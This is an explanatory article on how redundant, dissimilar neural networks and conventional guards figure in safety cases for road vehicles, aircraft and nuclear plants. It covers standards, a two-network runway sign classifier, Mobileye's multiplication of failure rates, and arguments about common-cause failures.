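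ISO 26262 also deals only with malfunctions. A detector that runs as designed and still misses a pedestrian has a performance limitation, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers both kinds of problem. It calls for a safety argument for the AI system and includes redundancy among the possible design measures, but it gives no common-cause fraction for learned errors.

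Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes methods for using AI within a safety function and for protecting AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. A multi-part technical specification, TS 22440, will follow. The scope of its guidance part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, includes architectures, as well as conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The part containing examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

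### Rules for aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, which dates from 2011, as a basis for approving airborne software. Its 1992 predecessor let a company offer diversity as an alternative to some standard assurance practices, but as Littlewood and colleagues explain, the company had to demonstrate the specific benefit it claimed. DO-178C takes much the same position. It states that the protection gained from dissimilar versions is not usually measurable, and treats them mainly as an extra safeguard once the software has met its normal verification objectives. Meeting those objectives does not entitle a developer to assign the software a failure rate either, so the developer has no failure rates for the individual versions to multiply together.

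Rules written for machine learning are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025, with general specifications for trustworthy AI drawn up in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its separate concept paper to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may be absent.

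In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs safely within its declared operating conditions, with a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. In that assessment, an applicant would have to account for two networks failing together.

The detailed engineering standard, ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on it jointly since 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

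Nuclear engineering comes closest to an official diversity score. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts differences between control systems into categories such as design, equipment manufacturer, function, input signals and software. Its worksheet assigns weighted points to each difference and compares the total with the scores of strategies that existing plants and other industries have used. The weights reflect expert judgement and how common each kind of difference was in earlier systems.

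An engineer can use this score to see whether a design is unusually uniform compared with past practice. But such a score cannot be converted to a joint failure probability. The categories also predate modern neural networks. Two networks on different processors, written in different languages by different companies, would get points for all those differences even if they were trained on the same images.

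### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. According to Littlewood and colleagues, certification did not depend on this diversity, which was an additional reason for confidence in aircraft that relied on software more than any earlier civil aircraft. Airbus therefore needed no figure for how often the versions would fail together.

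Boeing faced the same requirements but chose not to use diverse software for the 777, because it wanted its engineers to communicate freely. Both companies still used different types of processor in their redundant computers.

Experience in service has not settled who was right. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no reported catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in several safety-critical systems that used diverse software. Versions had sometimes disagreed, but a disagreement does not prove that diversity prevented an accident, because versions can also disagree after a temporary hardware fault or when two correct versions round a number differently. Manufacturers reported some genuine software faults, none of them threatening. Littlewood and colleagues also noted that it was unclear whether the same effort spent on other methods would have made the systems just as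 reliable.

### A runway sign classifier with two networks

A research project has gone further than Airbus by using diversity to replace some of the normal evidence. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, describe a system that reads airport signs with an onboard camera. It could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

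Aviation engineers assign software a design assurance level from A, the strictest, to E, according to the consequences of failure. An earlier, single-network version of the classifier only informed the pilot and needed level D, but the new version needs level C. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two dissimilar level D networks and a safety monitor can together reach level C.

They made the networks differ in several ways:

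| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | YOLOv2, which detects objects in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which uses two stages |
| Main image-processing part | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One team member | A different team member |

The design also requires different hardware and separate verification teams, although the study did not put the networks on aircraft hardware.

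The monitor blocks the output if the two networks name different signs, or if the overlap between their boxes is less than 0.32 of the total area the boxes cover. This limit is loose, since two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass. Dmitriev and colleagues chose it to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, not to achieve a particular rate of undetected errors.

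| What the networks report | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct sign, in about the same place | Passes the answer | Correct output |
| Different signs | Blocks the answer | Detected error |
| The same wrong sign, in about the same place | Passes the answer | Undetected error |
| Nothing, although a sign is there | Has no disagreement to detect | Missed sign |

The safety argument depends on how often the last two cases occur, and Dmitriev and colleagues did not count them. They measured how closely the boxes overlapped on test images from the first simulator, and found an average of 0.66. They regard the spread of these values as consistent with the dissimilar design. But overlap measures how the networks' outputs differ, so it supports the first claim in the chain and provides little evidence for the third. Counting might not have helped much, because the second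 network reached an average precision of 100 percent on its test images, leaving few errors to compare.

The two sets of images also share a specification. It covers three US airports in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at dawn, in the morning, in the afternoon and at dusk. It omits night. Using two simulators makes it less likely that both networks learn the same flaw in the graphics, but it does not protect against conditions missing from the shared specification.

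Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 certification objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network models instead of the final code on aircraft hardware. They justified the other five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These five included tracing the network's detailed design back to its requirements and showing that the tests covered the software adequately.

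The substitution is attractive because nobody knows how to meet those objectives for a neural network in the usual way. But it makes the safety case depend on how rarely the networks fail together. Airbus's case for certification would have been valid even if Airbus had been wrong about the benefit of diversity, whereas the justification for five objectives fails if the sign classifier's networks often make the same mistake.

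### Multiplying failure rates at Mobileye

Mobileye relies on diversity more heavily still, because it obtains a number by multiplying the miss probabilities of its camera and radar-lidar subsystems.

Mobileye has some good reasons to expect different failures. Besides using different sensors, it builds critical functions within each subsystem in more than one way. For example, the camera subsystem detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating from several cameras. Triangulation does not depend on a vehicle looking like those in the training images, so it might detect an overturned lorry that the first method misses. Mobileye can also test its camera functions on recordings from billions of miles driven by customers with its driver-assistance systems.

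All of this makes a low joint failure probability more plausible, but does not justify multiplying the systems' individual failure probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby, who do not discuss Mobileye, call the general argument for multiplying "naive". In their example, two systems that each fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands would both fail on at most 1 in 100 million if their failures were independent. They object that validating this independence is infeasible, and they see no strong reason to believe in it because some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

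Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a hard situation is an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The self-driving car ran over her and dragged her several yards. They doubt that any training set would have included such a scene. They add that difficult cases do not seem to become scarce as developers collect more of them, so more data may not remove the shared failures.

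Even a small share of failures with a common cause would undermine the calculation. If 1 percent of each system's failures had a cause that also made the other fail, the two would fail together on about one in a million demands, 100 times as often as the product of their failure rates. Mobileye's published methodology includes no measurement of that share.

### Guidance against assuming independence

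*Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, is part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems. For redundancy in cars, it recommends against assuming that failures are independent, which rules out simply multiplying failure probabilities. It recommends that developers instead consider the failure correlation, basing it on experimental data where possible. It also recommends looking for new errors after retraining, since a network can improve on average and still become worse at something it used to do well.

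The guidance still recommends diversity, which it calls a sound principle. It suggests using sensors from different manufacturers, varying the training data, architectures and development tools, and having a test team independent of the developers. Developers should weigh the benefits of diversity against the extra complexity and openings for attackers.

Two small vehicles provided practical experience. One was a golf cart that measured distances with both a stereo camera and a lidar. With only two measurements, a majority vote could not settle a disagreement, so the cart relied on the lidar and used the camera as a check. This gives up part of the benefit of redundancy, because the camera may be right when the lidar is wrong.

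The cart's lidar also had to act as a safety monitor for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports a case from laboratory tests in which the lidar either failed to detect such an obstacle or measured its distance poorly. Although the two sensors used different physical principles, both were weak in the area where the lidar was supposed to cover for the camera. The problem had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation, so a safety case that relied on the design documents and the simulation would have missed it.

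The other vehicle was a radio-controlled model car. One network classified the car's position as a straight or a corner, then passed control to a network specialised for that part of the track. This arrangement clearly outperformed a single network in initial offline tests, but the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist. A component that selects between diverse networks can become a single point of failure, so the safety case needs evidence for it as well.

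### A simpler guard

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a safety case that depends as little as possible on neural networks. They propose a guard, a separate component that checks the main system and intervenes when it detects danger. The guard would be conventional software or hardware, simple enough for engineers to understand its behaviour almost completely. The main evidence would then concern the guard, which changes what the safety case needs to show about the networks.

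Some tasks suit this approach well. A drone that is safe anywhere inside a fixed area needs only a conventional navigation system to check its position and another to turn it back. An autonomous shuttle bus might run on a dedicated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements for harder tasks such as driving, where one part of the system builds a model of the surroundings and another decides how to act.

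| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| One AI perception system, no guard | Not assured |
| The same, plus a checker that uses the same model of the surroundings | Not assured, because an error in the model misleads both |
| Two diverse perception systems with separate models, one for driving and one for the checker | Not assured, because nothing compares the models |
| Two diverse perception systems that build one model, plus a checker | Weakly assured |
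| The same, plus a conventional emergency guard | Assured by the guard |

The table shows why a second network is not automatically useful. If the driving system and its checker each have their own model, and the checker's model omits a pedestrian, the checker will approve a dangerous action. Separate models help only if the system compares or combines them.

In the last arrangement, the networks only have to keep emergencies rare enough for the guard's abrupt interventions to be tolerable, so developers do not have to show that the networks almost never fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby take this idea from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system tries to correct problems before the shutdown system has to act. Developers could also test directly whether the networks meet a target of, say, one emergency intervention per 10,000 kilometres.

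A good enough guard is hard to build for a car. Without AI, a guard can detect only simple things, such as an object ahead, and may respond only by braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They also cite US accident data with 37 categories of crash, many of which forward braking would not prevent. A more sensitive guard would catch more hazards but raise more false alarms.

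They suggest a set of guards, each designed for particular conditions such as motorway driving or dense traffic, with a detector that selects the right one. The detector would need its own strong evidence, because it could make the same kind of mistake as the selecting network in the model car. For tasks where no conventional guard can recognise the hazard, the developer has only diverse networks, which provide weak assurance.

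### Diversity without numerical credit

Lacking a number for diversity is not a good reason to leave it out of a safety case. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues compare diversity to insurance. Development processes produce very variable results, and a second version protects against a single version turning out unusually bad.

Suppose a process has a 5 percent chance of leaving a network with a serious weakness that testing does not reveal. If a second network shares the weakness in half of those cases, the chance that the whole system has it under the either-of-two rule falls to 2.5 percent. The second network halves the risk even though the networks' weaknesses are far from independent. An assessor who cannot justify the "half" cannot use the 2.5 percent in a safety calculation, but can still see that the second network is likely to help.

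Developers can also use a second network to find faults, by running both networks on the same unlabelled recordings and inspecting the images on which they disagree. Littlewood and colleagues note that comparing versions this way may reduce the cost of verifying them, although building several versions multiplies other costs.

Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, who include engineers from the aircraft maker Saab, make a stronger claim in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*. They believe that neural networks in aircraft need diverse redundant systems, partly because the most dangerous type of error changes during a flight. On approach, false detections matter most, because a landing system must not mistake a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, the greater danger is missing an obstacle on the runway. Several monitors, each designed for one of these errors,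 could handle both better than one network. But the researchers expect such monitors to be extremely difficult to design, and conclude that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify the effort.

Regulators could therefore require diversity for some functions without giving it numerical credit. Airbus used diversity in much the same way. The main objection is cost, because a second network needs its own data, computing power and maintenance, and the same money might improve the first network more. The added complexity can also cause new kinds of failure.

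The benefit also depends on holding each network to the standard it would have to meet alone. Suppose a single detector may miss at most 1,000 pedestrians per million, but a developer using two accepts detectors that each miss 3,000. If their failure correlation is 0.37, as for the least similar pair of ImageNet classifiers, both will miss about 1,120 pedestrians per million, making the pair less safe than a single detector that met the original limit.
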